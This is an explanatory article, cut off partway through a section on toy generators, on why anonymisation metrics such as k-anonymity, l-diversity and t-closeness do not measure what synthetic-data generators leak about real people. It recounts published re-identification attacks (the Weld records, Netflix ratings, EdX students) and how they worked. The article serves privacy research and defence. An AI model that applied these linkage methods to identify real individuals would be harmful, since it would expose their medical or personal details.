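# Why k-anonymity and similar anonymisation metrics fail to measure privacy for generative models

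## Records, generators and three kinds of disclosure

Synthetic data are artificial records generated from a statistical model that has been fitted to real ones. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies share them in place of records about patients, survey respondents or customers, so that outsiders can study patterns without seeing anyone's real record. The US National Institutes of Health has made synthetic Covid-19 records available, and Israel has released a synthetic version of its register of live births. Synthetic data are attractive partly because real data are hard to get. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, cite success rates between 0 and 58 per cent for researchers who tried to obtain data for meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

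Anonymisation is an older practice in which the data holder edits real records until an outsider can no longer tell whose they are. The best-known score for anonymised tables is k-anonymity, which concerns how many records share the same identifying details. A generative model, also called a generator, produces synthetic records. Whether scores like k-anonymity are informative about synthetic records depends on how the generator produces them and on what an attacker could learn from them.

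### The same patients, released twice

In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, a talk about the same project, Pilgram compares the two practices on three patients. The table shows their real records, an anonymised version with coarser ages, and three records from a generative model. BMI (body mass index) measures weight relative to height.

| Version | Age | Sex | BMI | Beta-blocker | Diuretic | Event |
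|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 64 | Male | 40 | Yes | Yes | Heart attack |
| Real | 62 | Male | 40 | Yes | No | Acute kidney injury |
| Real | 68 | Male | 40 | Yes | Yes | Heart failure |
| Coarsened | 60–69 | Male | 40 | Yes | Yes | Heart attack |
| Coarsened | 60–69 | Male | 40 | Yes | No | Acute kidney injury |
| Coarsened | 60–69 | Male | 40 | Yes | Yes | Heart failure |
| Synthetic | 67 | Male | 41 | No | Yes | Heart attack |
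| Synthetic | 69 | Male | 40 | Yes | No | Acute kidney injury |
| Synthetic | 68 | Male | 39 | Yes | Yes | Heart attack |

Each coarsened row still describes one real patient. His medicines and diagnosis are unchanged, and only his exact age has been replaced with an age band. Because all three men now share the same age band, sex and BMI, someone who knows that a neighbour is 64 cannot tell which row is the neighbour's.

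The synthetic rows do not belong to real patients, and the model could as easily have produced any number of them. One row describes a man of 68 who had a heart attack, but the real patient of that age had heart failure, so anyone who took the row for his would infer the wrong diagnosis. The synthetic man of 69 matches the real patient of 62 in every column except age. Nobody can tell from the table whether the model copied that patient or generated a common combination of values independently.

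Privacy researchers sort the columns of such a table by what an attacker could do with them. Direct identifiers, such as social security numbers, each identify one person on their own, and Pilgram and colleagues assume that the data holder removes them before training any model. Quasi-identifiers can help identify a person when combined. Age, sex and BMI are quasi-identifiers here because a colleague or relative may know them, or an attacker may find them in another source. The remaining columns, the medicines and the event, are sensitive attributes, which an attacker would like to find out.

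Where the line falls is a matter of judgement, even within a single column headed "diagnosis". A preprint of the framework by Pilgram and colleagues reports an objection from its expert panel that an attacker might learn of somebody's obesity or diabetes from photographs or social media, whereas a patient with interstitial nephropathy, a kidney disease, may not even recognise the term.

### How a generator works

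A generator for tables learns how the columns vary together and then draws new rows in roughly the same proportions. The Bayesian network is among the easiest kinds to follow. It consists of a diagram, in which every column is a node and arrows mark which columns depend on which, and a set of probabilities for each node. Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, compared several generators on more than 360,000 cancer cases from a US registry, and fitted their network in two steps. They first searched for a tree of arrows, with each column depending directly on at most one other, that came close to the joint distribution of the real data. They then estimated the probabilities by maximum likelihood, which for categories comes down to counting proportions. In general form, the network gives a whole record x the probability

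p(x) = product over all columns v of p(x_v | values of the columns with arrows into v).

Take an invented file of 1,000 patients with three columns: whether the patient is over 65, takes a diuretic, and has had an acute kidney injury. Suppose that the arrows run from age to diuretic and from diuretic to injury. In the file, 400 patients are over 65. Of these, 240 take a diuretic (60 per cent), against 120 of the 600 younger patients (20 per cent). Of the 360 people on diuretics, 54 have had the injury (15 per cent), against 32 of the 640 others (5 per cent). To make a record, the computer draws the age group first, then draws the diuretic answer using the percentage for that age group, then the injury using the percentage for that diuretic answer. A synthetic patient who is over 65, takes a diuretic and has had the injury therefore comes up with probability

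0.4 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.036,

or about 36 times in every 1,000 rows. At no point in the sampling does the computer look up a real patient.

The output can still be harmful. Suppose the file records age in single years and only one patient, a man who takes a diuretic, is 93. The proportion of 93-year-olds on diuretics is then one out of one. The network stores this like any other probability, so every synthetic 93-year-old will also take a diuretic, which reproduces that man's prescription.

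Real generators have shown the same weakness. In *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, Drechsler and Haensch (2024) describe a method that used decision trees to predict each variable from all the others. In a dataset with many categories, the other variables could determine the value completely, and the generator then replicated most of the original records. They point out that this fault is easy to avoid. In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) found less drastic copying in a case study on cardiovascular risk that also used a probabilistic network. Their output contained a few "clones" of real patients, which did not seem to become more common with larger samples.

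A simple network misses relationships that involve several columns at once, which is one reason developers have turned to more flexible models. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into records, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The generator usually has no direct access to the real data, but the discriminator does, and its feedback passes information about the data to the generator. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from noisy versions of real records, and can then turn pure noise into a plausible row step by step. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) tests a diffusion model, TabDDPM, alongside a GAN, a Bayesian network and GReaT, a language model that treats a row as a sequence of text fragments and writes new rows piece by piece. An auditor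 cannot read off the equivalent of the 93-year-old's entry from any of these neural models as easily as from a table of percentages.

### What the data holder releases

Releases differ in two ways that matter below. The first is how much of the real data they keep. Fully synthetic data contain only records sampled from a fitted model. Partially synthetic data are real records in which the holder has replaced some values, usually the sensitive or identifying ones. In 1993, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed full synthesis and Roderick Little proposed partial synthesis. The US Federal Reserve Board first used partial synthesis in practice in 1997, when it replaced monetary values at high risk of disclosure in its Survey of Consumer Finances.

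In a partially synthetic table, each row still comes from one real person, so an attacker can try to identify that person, and the data holder can estimate how often the attacker would be right. Drechsler and Haensch argue that this measurement is meaningless for fully synthetic data, because its rows no longer correspond one-to-one with real people. In practice, a partially synthetic table can be close to fully synthetic. The US Census Bureau's synthetic version of its income survey, first released in 2007, replaces almost all of more than 600 variables.

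This section covers only some of the data that people call synthetic. In *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) reserve the word for data from a model fitted to individual records. They use "simulated data" for rows invented from published averages and expert knowledge, and rate its disclosure risk as low because standard checks on the averages suffice. They rate the risk of synthetic data as high and say that both the table and the model need protection.

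The other difference is between releasing a table and giving access to the model. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) dates the older practice to roughly 2018–2022, when a company would train a generator, draw one synthetic dataset to stand in for the sensitive one, and discard the generator. Newer products let customers query the model through a web interface or from their own software. Customers can draw as many datasets as they like, or ask for records of a particular kind, for example to correct an imbalance between groups. Access to a model's outputs alone is called black-box access, while white-box access also includes its internal parameters.

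In the invented hospital file, one patient in 1,000 is 93, so an attacker with a single synthetic table of 1,000 rows has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one 93-year-old. With ten such tables, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. A customer who can specify the age can request such a record directly. The share of 93-year-olds in the output would also hint at how few real patients of that age are in the file. A privacy check on one table covers only the records in that table, so Pilgram and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating a trained model report results for several of its synthetic datasets as well as for individual ones.

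### Identity, attribute and membership disclosure

Identity disclosure occurs when an attacker correctly assigns a person to a released record. Pilgram illustrates it with Jane, a woman born in 1989, and a list of eleven patients that gives sex, year of birth and a code for a drug. Only one woman on the list was born in 1989, so a colleague who knows Jane's age and knows she is on the list can find her line and see which drug she takes. Fully synthetic data should contain no line for Jane, but a generator that overfits may recreate one, because it reproduces accidents of its training data along with the general patterns.

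In attribute disclosure, an attacker learns a sensitive value about a person because that person's record was used, even if the attacker can't tell which record is theirs. For example, Pilgram's next list contains three women born in 1989, all with breast cancer. If Jane is one of them, her diagnosis is clear, and an employer might learn of it before she has chosen to tell anyone.

Membership disclosure is narrower, because the attacker learns only that a person's record was in the training data, the real records from which the model learned. That would often be of little interest, but Drechsler and Haensch give the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' Survey of Prison Inmates as a case where it would matter. Anyone who learns that a person's answers are in that file also learns that the person has been in prison.

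### Facts about a population and facts about a person

An inference about a person counts as attribute disclosure only if it was possible "because that person's record was used". Smokers are about 25 times more likely than others to die of lung cancer, and a doctor who knows this can infer a higher risk for any smoker, including one who has never appeared in a medical dataset. Pilgram and colleagues conclude that a correct inference about a sensitive attribute is not in itself a privacy violation. Researchers want the data so that they can find relationships like the one between smoking and lung cancer. If a metric counted every accurate prediction as a leak, synthetic data would score best when it preserved no useful relationships.

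Population-level information would be much the same whether or not any particular person had taken part, but individual-level information would change. In the invented file, removing one of the 240 patients over 65 who take a diuretic lowers the proportion taking one in that age group from 60 per cent to 59.9 per cent (239 out of 399). An attacker who uses the figure to guess about that patient does practically as well without the patient's record as with it. Removing the 93-year-old from the version with exact ages leaves the network with no entry for 93, so anything the attacker learned about his prescription came from his own record.

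An evaluator can approximate this comparison by checking whether an attacker who has the synthetic data predicts sensitive values more accurately for people in the training data than for similar people outside it. Only the extra accuracy counts as disclosure. Ganev and De Cristofaro make the same distinction.

This boundary leaves out harm to groups. A synthetic dataset may reveal that some neighbourhood or ethnic group has a high rate of a stigmatised illness, and insurers or employers may then treat everyone in the group worse, whether or not they are in the dataset. Pilgram and colleagues accept that such harm is real. Their panel nevertheless agreed, with a median rating of 5 out of 5, that measures of attribute disclosure should apply to people in the dataset and that harm to groups needs a broader ethical framework. That division seems reasonable, provided that nobody takes a good privacy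 score as proof that a release will hurt no one.

### What a measure would have to depend on

Suppose a synthetic table contains a 93-year-old man who takes a diuretic. A generator trained on the record of a real patient who fits this description might have produced that row, but so might one trained only on other patients' records from a different hospital. If both generators produce identical tables, a score computed from the table alone must be the same for both, although only one generator was trained on his record.

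A score can also compare the released table with the training data, or measure how the output of the process that produced the table would change if one person's record were missing. In *Synthetic Data*, a report commissioned by the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) argue that only the last approach can be rigorous. They hold that strict notions of privacy, such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the output, are requirements on the mechanism that generates a dataset, and that no direct comparison of synthetic with real records can replace them. If they are right, many of the scores in common use evaluate the released data when they should evaluate the process that generated it.

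## Linkage attacks and the metrics built to stop them

The best-known metrics that use only the released table were developed in response to linkage attacks. In a linkage attack, someone matches a table without names to another source that has names, using the attributes the two share. k-anonymity limits how precise that match can be. Two later metrics, l-diversity and t-closeness, limit what an attacker can learn from an imprecise match.

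### The governor's medical records

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts bought health insurance for state employees. It held nearly a hundred attributes on each medical encounter of about 135,000 employees and family members. The commission believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, the governor, William Weld, assured the public that patients' privacy was safe.

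Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student at MIT, tested that assurance on Weld himself, as she recounts in *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002). The insurance records still contained each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode). She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. It gave the same three details next to each voter's name and address. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three were men, and only one of those three lived in his ZIP code. Anyone who searched the insurance data for that birth date, sex and ZIP code could therefore read the governor's diagnoses, procedures and medicines.

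Most other voters in Cambridge were nearly as easy to identify. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*, by Samarati and Sweeney, reports that 12 per cent of the 54,805 people on the city's voter list had a birth date no other voter shared. Birth date and sex together were unique for 29 per cent, birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69 per cent, and birth date and full postal code for 97 per cent. The shares climb quickly because each added attribute multiplies the number of possible combinations. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, far more than the number of voters.

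Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, extended the estimate to the whole country, using 1990 census counts of how many people in each age group lived in each ZIP code. She concluded that 87 per cent of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were probably unique by birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The figure was 53 per cent when she used the town instead of the ZIP code, and 18 per cent when she used the county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census and put the ZIP code figure at 63 per cent.

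Estimates like these depend on how many people live in a ZIP code. Seventy-eight years of birth dates and two sexes give 56,940 combinations. If 8,000 residents are spread evenly over them, each has about an 87 per cent chance of having a unique combination. With 25,000 residents, the chance falls to about 64 per cent. On either published estimate, most Americans are vulnerable to this kind of match.

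The Weld re-identification is less certain than its reputation suggests. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) describes it as only "purportedly achieved" with the voter list. The list omits unregistered residents, so a man whose details are unique on it may still share them with someone else in the town. Sweeney's team later studied 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which shares DNA data. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney named 241 of these, or 42 per cent, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

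### Films as identifiers

In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its film recommendations. Each record gave the film, a score from 1 to 5 and the date. The data had no columns for birth date, sex or postcode, the kinds of details that a data holder can foresee as risky.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, imagined an attacker who knows a few films that somebody has watched, perhaps from a chat at work. Their algorithm scores every record in the data against this knowledge. Each film with a similar rating and date raises a record's score, and a film that few people have rated raises it more than a popular one. The algorithm declares a match only if the best record beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

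Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough for an attacker to identify 68 per cent of subscribers. Eight ratings were enough to identify 99 per cent, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Without dates, an attacker could still identify 84 per cent from six correct ratings out of eight, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular.

The two researchers also tried the attack with public reviews from a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. They found two strong matches, one of them 28 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. Nobody could confirm the matches, and the sample was too small to estimate how many subscribers were exposed this way. But one of the matched records contained ratings that the person had not posted publicly, and the researchers could use them to guess at the person's politics and religion.

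A single rating does little to identify a subscriber, because hundreds of others may have given the same one. But almost any handful of ratings together can identify someone as well as a birth date and postcode can. Which ratings identify a victim depends on which ones the attacker happens to know, so they differ from victim to victim. Nobody can therefore divide the columns of such data in advance into quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes, yet each of the metrics below begins with that division.

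### Making twelve patients 3-anonymous

Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998. Write QI for the chosen set of quasi-identifiers and r[QI] for a record's values on them. A released table T is k-anonymous if, for every record r in T,

number of records s in T with s[QI] = r[QI] ≥ k.

Records with the same values on all the quasi-identifiers form an equivalence class, and k-anonymity requires every class to hold at least k records. As Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) explain in *t-Closeness*, someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers then cannot pick out that person's record with confidence above 1/k.

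Data holders usually reach k by generalisation, such as replacing exact ages with age bands, and by suppression, which removes a value or a whole record. The invented table below shows twelve patients before and after both steps, with age, sex and postcode as quasi-identifiers and k = 3.

| Patient | Age | Sex | Postcode | Released age | Released sex | Released postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
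| 1 | 31 | F | 50121 | 30–39 | * | 5012* | Asthma |
| 2 | 34 | M | 50122 | 30–39 | * | 5012* | Diabetes |
| 3 | 36 | F | 50121 | 30–39 | * | 5012* | Cancer |
| 4 | 38 | M | 50122 | 30–39 | * | 5012* | Asthma |
| 5 | 42 | F | 50121 | 40–49 | * | 5012* | Cancer |
| 6 | 45 | M | 50122 | 40–49 | * | 5012* | Cancer |
| 7 | 47 | F | 50122 | 40–49 | * | 5012* | Cancer |
| 8 | 61 | M | 50131 | 60–69 | * | 5013* | Heart disease |
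| 9 | 64 | F | 50132 | 60–69 | * | 5013* | Diabetes |
| 10 | 66 | M | 50131 | 60–69 | * | 5013* | Asthma |
| 11 | 69 | F | 50132 | 60–69 | * | 5013* | Heart disease |
| 12 | 93 | M | 50132 | removed | removed | removed | removed |

At the start every patient is unique, because no two have the same age. Grouping ages into ten-year bands creates some pairs but leaves patients 5, 6, 7 and 12 unique. Cutting the last digit of the postcode joins patients 5 and 7, but no class has more than two members. Hiding everyone's sex produces classes of four, three and four, but the man of 93 is still unique. The data holder removes his record, and the remaining eleven are 3-anonymous.

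The holder could have kept his record by widening the oldest band to "60 and over", but this would have made the ages of the four patients in their sixties less precise. Samarati and Sweeney look for a minimal solution, which coarsens the data no more than is needed to reach the chosen k.

### Homogeneity and l-diversity

A neighbour who knows that a 45-year-old man from postcode 50122 is in this file can learn his diagnosis, just as Jane's employer could learn hers, because all three patients in his class have cancer. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity* (2007), call this the homogeneity attack and roughly estimate how often it would succeed. They consider 60,000 records with three possible diagnoses, equally common and unrelated to the quasi-identifiers, divided into 12,000 classes of five. The chance that the other four members of a class share the first one's diagnosis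 is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. About 148 classes would therefore have a single diagnosis, which would expose 740 people in a 5-anonymous table.

Outside knowledge can also reveal a patient's diagnosis when the matching records list different ones. In their example, an attacker knows that a Japanese patient's record is one of four, two listing heart disease and two a viral infection. Because heart disease is rare among Japanese people, the attacker infers that the patient has a viral infection.

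l-diversity requires every equivalence class to contain at least l "well-represented" sensitive values. The simplest reading is l different values. That permits a class in which 98 of 100 patients have the same disease, so there are stricter readings. Let p(s) be the share of a class with sensitive value s. Entropy l-diversity requires

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l,

where the left side, the entropy, is highest when all values are equally common. Recursive (c, l)-diversity instead sorts the values by how often they occur in the class, r₁ being the count of the commonest and rₘ that of the rarest, and requires

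r₁ < c(r_l + r_(l+1) + … + rₘ)

for a constant c that the data holder chooses. The commonest value then cannot outweigh the rarer ones by too much.

In the worked table, the holder can repair the weak class by merging the patients in their thirties and forties into one band, 30–49. Of the seven patients in the merged class, four have cancer, two have asthma and one has diabetes. The class's entropy is about 0.96, the natural logarithm of 2.6, and the older class scores 2.8, so the table has entropy 2.6-diversity. The neighbour can now put the chance of cancer at four in seven, and would have to rule out both asthma and diabetes to be certain. Machanavajjhala and colleagues explain that, in general, an attacker needs l − 1 damaging facts about a person to eliminate the alternatives.

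Some tables cannot meet such a rule at a useful level. If 90 per cent of patients have heart problems, at least one class will have a rate of 90 per cent or higher, however the data holder groups the records.

### Skewness and t-closeness

Li and colleagues found a more basic fault in l-diversity, which is that it ignores how common each value is in the whole file. Their example is a file of 10,000 test results for a virus, of which 1 per cent are positive. An equivalence class with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as two values can be under any of the definitions above, yet everyone in it appears to have a 50 per cent chance of infection instead of 1 per cent. They call this the skewness attack. A class with 49 positives and one negative also has the same diversity score as a class with one positive and 49 negatives, although almost nobody would mind being in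 the second.

t-closeness compares each class with the whole table. If P is the distribution of the sensitive attribute in a class and Q its distribution in the table, the requirement for every class is

D(P, Q) ≤ t,

where D measures the distance between the two distributions. When the values are categories and every pair counts as equally far apart, D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

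D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

D is 0.97 for the class with 49 positives and 0.01 for the class with 49 negatives. In the 3-anonymous table above, the all-cancer class has a distance of 0.64 from the eleven released records. After the merger, the largest distance in the table is 0.39.

Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance for numbers and for diseases grouped into families. It treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. This addresses another weakness of l-diversity. A class with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 contains three different values, but an attacker learns that everyone in it is badly paid. In a table with salaries from 3,000 to 11,000, that class is at a distance of 0.375 from the table's overall distribution, compared with 0.167 for a class with 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000. Li and colleagues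 also found the weakness in real data. They generated all 21 minimal tables with entropy 2-diversity from 30,162 US census records, and 13 of the tables had at least one class containing only closely related occupations.

Li and colleagues compare each class with Q, so they limit only what readers learn about its members beyond the figures for the whole file. This is the same distinction between population and person as in the smoking example. They admit that t is hard to interpret. A rise in someone's apparent risk from 1 to 11 per cent and a rise from 40 to 50 per cent both give a distance of 0.1, though the first is far more alarming. Because t-closeness does not prevent identity disclosure, they suggest using it together with k-anonymity.

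### Counting people outside the file

k-anonymity counts matching rows in the release, but a linkage attacker searches among everyone in the population. k-map counts there instead, and requires every released record to match at least k people in the population. If three men in the area are 93, the patient of that age satisfies 3-map although he is alone in the file. That is enough against an attacker who doesn't know whether he was ever a patient, and no help against one who does. Sweeney preferred to enforce k on the release because a data holder seldom knows what outside sources contain. It is also the safer choice, since k rows about k different people imply at least k matching people outside.

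Delta-presence addresses membership disclosure. It requires that, given the release and a list of the population, the probability that any listed person is in the file stays between δ_min and δ_max. The released table has four patients in their sixties in area 5013*. If ten people of that age live there, each has a 0.4 probability of being in the file. If only four do, the probability is 1, and anyone with the table and the population list can tell that all four were patients.

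### Failures on edited real records

All of these guarantees depend on the data holder having listed the right quasi-identifiers, which Sweeney states as an assumption. Samarati and Sweeney concede that no one can foresee every possible link, because there are too many semi-public and private sources, such as pharmacy records, survey responses and membership lists.

A second release can undo the first even when the list is correct. Sweeney gives two versions of one medical table, both 2-anonymous. One blurs the ZIP code of a white man with shortness of breath and the other blurs his year of birth:

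| Version | Race | Birth | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code blurred | White | 1964 | Male | 0213* | Short of breath |
| Birth year blurred | White | 1960–69 | Male | 02138 | Short of breath |
| Combined | White | 1964 | Male | 02138 | Short of breath |

In each version he shares his quasi-identifiers with two other patients. But he is the only white patient with that complaint, so anyone with both versions can link his rows and single him out. Sweeney's remedy is to build every later release from the earlier one, or to treat everything already published as a quasi-identifier. This is feasible for one careful data holder, but much less so for several organisations with data on the same people.

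Both problems occurred in a dataset from EdX, the online learning platform of Harvard and MIT. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) examined the records of 476,532 students, which the two universities had published after making them 5-anonymous. The universities had applied 5-anonymity to each of 17 sets of quasi-identifiers, but not to the sets combined. Sixteen of the sets each covered one course and included the student's sex, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. The last covered enrolment in all the courses. When Cohen combined the sets, 33,925 students, or 7.1 per cent, were unique. Many students had left their sex, birth year or education blank, which makes a match uncertain, but 9,125 remained unique even if a blank could stand for any value.

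The enrolment set was not 5-anonymous even on its own, and 245 students were unique on it. Cohen suspects that the universities achieved k = 5 for enrolments, then deleted rows while working on the other sets, which shrank some of the equivalence classes. Removing records from a k-anonymous table can therefore break its k-anonymity.

Cohen then took the role of an employer and bought a month's subscription to LinkedIn's recruiting service for $119.95. Cohen searched for 135 students whose course certificates, combined with at most one demographic detail, made them unique. Three profiles matched, and each of the three students had also enrolled in a course without completing it, which they might not want an employer to know. Cohen was not allowed to contact them and is roughly 90 to 95 per cent confident in the matches.

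k-anonymity is also hard to apply to tables with many attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million combinations, so in a file of 100,000 people, most of those who differ from the norm will match no one else exactly. A data holder who treats all twenty as quasi-identifiers has to remove most of their detail, and one who leaves some out is assuming that no attacker knows them. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that the vast majority of Netflix records had no similar record among the half-million in the dataset. They concluded that k-anonymity fails completely on this kind of data.

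Cohen's downcoding attack recovers hidden detail from a k-anonymous release itself. It challenges the defence that k-anonymity protects people if the holder treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier and accepts the loss of detail, a case in which l-diversity and t-closeness add nothing. Suppose that k = 2 and two people appear in the release as "not rich", with "old" or "young" hidden. If both were old or both were young, a minimal procedure, which hides no more than it must, would have published that value because the two rows would still have matched. Since the value is hidden, one person must be old and the other young. The attacker can therefore write out two distinct rows, which breaks 2-anonymity without any outside data.

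Cohen proves that for some data distributions, and some ways of coarsening the values, every minimal procedure of this kind is vulnerable to downcoding. In one construction, the attacker almost always recovers more specific values for a fixed share of the records, in at least three-eighths of their attributes. (Cohen also turns downcoding into the singling-out attacks that Cohen and Nissim had proposed as a legal test.) The proof shows that k-anonymity guarantees nothing without assumptions about the data. It does not show that a typical release leaks this much, because Cohen chose the distributions to make the attack work and left tests on real anonymisation software for later. As far as Cohen knows, none of the free packages guarantees minimal output.

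### The defenders' reply

Practitioners have long objected that the famous cases prove less than people think. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls Sweeney's work important but does not see it as an indictment of de-identification. On this view, a release with full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes is simply a bad release. Cohen quotes a similar argument from El Emam and colleagues, who set aside the earlier attacks because the data were "improperly deidentified" and see no convincing evidence of failure where experts followed the regulations. Defenders add that the attackers were highly skilled researchers, and that privacy law requires protection only against means of re-identification that are reasonably likely to be used, a lower standard than cryptographers apply.

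The EdX release weakens the first part of this reply. Harvard professors with privacy expertise supervised it, the universities' lawyers guided it, and the team documented its methods and judged the risk of re-identification low. The attack needed a cheap subscription and some patient searching. It found three people in a file of nearly half a million, which is a fair point in the release's defence, but that number depends heavily on how many people Cohen looked for. Low observed rates are generally weak evidence, since someone who identifies a neighbour for private purposes has no reason to publish the result.

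The argument from controlled release is stronger. A hospital can give its data to named researchers under a contract that forbids linking, and Sweeney herself recommends policies and contracts for the risks that k-anonymity cannot remove. The Netflix and EdX files were public, and the Massachusetts commission sold its data to industry, so none of these cases shows that an edited table is unsafe under controlled release. However, much of the protection in that setting comes from the limits on access and use, and the same table with the same k would be riskier on a public website.

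For a given list of quasi-identifiers, k-anonymity groups the released records that share the same values, and k is the size of the smallest group. Within each group, l-diversity measures how varied the sensitive values are, and t-closeness measures how far their distribution differs from that of the whole file. A count of matching rows is also a count of people only if each row belongs to a different real person, which Sweeney's definitions assume.

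## Why these metrics do not measure leakage from a generative model

The guarantees of k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness depend on rows corresponding to real people, but in a fully synthetic table no row belongs to a real person. Current software still computes all three metrics for such tables. The results describe the synthetic table correctly, but they do not measure how much an attacker could learn from it about the people in the training data.

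### Four premises of a linkage attack

k-anonymity relies on four assumptions that can all be false for fully synthetic data. The attack on Governor Weld's medical records depended on the first three: each record in the insurance data came from one person, a record that matched only Weld's details was his, and its diagnoses were true of him. The fourth is that a data holder can measure the risk by counting the records in the released table that share each combination of quasi-identifiers.

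Rows in a synthetic table do not correspond to individual people, because the data holder chooses how many rows to generate. The invented hospital file has one 93-year-old man among its 1,000 patients, so a synthetic table of 10,000 rows will contain about ten 93-year-olds. There is a 97 per cent chance that it will contain at least five, which is enough for 5-anonymity at that age. Yet all these rows come from one real patient, and each repeats his prescription. In an edited table, ten matching rows would mean ten people whom an attacker could not tell apart, but here the data holder has raised k just by generating more rows.

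In synthetic data, a match on the quasi-identifiers is also no longer evidence of identity, because synthetic rows match real people by chance. The 2026 documentation of *riskutility*, a package for the statistical language R that scores anonymised and synthetic tables, includes an example in which 500 "original" records are drawn at random, each with an age between 18 and 85, a sex, one of three levels of education, one of five regions and an income. Another 500 "synthetic" records are drawn independently in the same way. At least one synthetic record matched 117 of the originals on age, sex, education and region, close to the 120 or so expected by chance.

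Even when a row matches someone, its other values may be false for that person. None of the 117 matches gave the right income, but this is weak evidence because two incomes rarely agree to the last digit. A coarser attribute would often be right by chance. In the hospital file, 60 per cent of patients over 65 take a diuretic. An attacker who picks a synthetic patient over 65 at random and assumes that a real patient over 65 has the same diuretic status will be right 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The attacker would do equally well with similar patients who were never in the file, so these correct guesses are not evidence of a leak.

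Pilgram and colleagues draw the same contrast between the two practices. An attacker who singles out a unique record in anonymised data generally learns something true about its owner, but may learn nothing true from the sensitive values of a unique synthetic record. Under a strict definition, attaching a name to a record is identity disclosure even if everything else in the record is wrong. They consider disclosure in this strict sense unlikely to add much harm in practice, and report that no current metric captures it.

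### One table, many possible sources

The fourth premise fails because k is computed from the released table alone, whereas leakage depends on how the output relates to the training data. Choosing better quasi-identifiers cannot fix this. As the earlier example of two generators with identical output showed, such a score is the same whether or not the generator learned from a given person's record.

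Trudslev, Lissandrini and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Privacy Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation*, set out two conditions that make this precise. They define a privacy metric as a function p(Y, Z) of a real table Y and a synthetic table Z, with values from 0 for complete privacy to 1 for none. From a well-designed metric they expect that

- p(Y, Z) = 1 if Z = Y;
- p(Y, Z) is very close to 0 if Y and Z are totally independent.

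No score computed from the released table alone can meet both conditions. For any released table Z, such a score f(Z) has the same value whatever the real data were. If the real data were identical to Z, f(Z) would have to equal 1. If the real data were some other table and a computer had drawn Z without reference to it, f(Z) would have to be close to 0. The score must therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

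The same limitation applies to edited records, where it does less harm. Domingo-Ferrer, Muralidhar and Bras-Amorós (2020), in *General Confidentiality and Utility Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing*, note that a file can, in rare cases, be k-anonymous before anyone edits it, so the data holder can publish it unchanged. They describe the result as anonymity at level k with zero confidentiality, since every value is the original one. k is still informative about such a file, because each row belongs to a real person and k limits how precisely an attacker can find that person's row. Synthetic rows don't belong to real people, so k does not limit what an attacker can learn about any real person.

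A score that compares the two tables can meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because independence depends on how Z was generated, which may not be clear even from both tables. The hospital file has three yes-or-no columns, so only eight different records are possible. Suppose a generator trained at a different hospital with the same rates draws 1,000 rows. The chance that all eight combinations appear is above 99.9 per cent. If they do, every patient at the first hospital has an exact match in the synthetic table, even though the generator never had access to that hospital's data.

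An evaluator has to examine the generation process to tell copying from coincidence, either by running the generator repeatedly on altered data or by using a mathematical proof about how it works. Comparing two tables can provide evidence, sometimes strong evidence, about that process, but counting the rows in one table cannot.

### Three toy generators

Three deliberately simple generators show how far a table's scores can drift from its leakage.

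A generator that picks ages, sexes, postcodes and diagnoses at random from a built-in list, without reading the training data, leaks nothing, because removing anyone's record would not change the probability of any output. But if it produces a table of ordinary size with exact ages and postcodes, some rows will almost certainly be unique, so k = 1. A class with one row has only one diagnosis, so the table fails l-diversity. That diagnosis is also far from the distribution in the whole table, so the table fails t-closeness.

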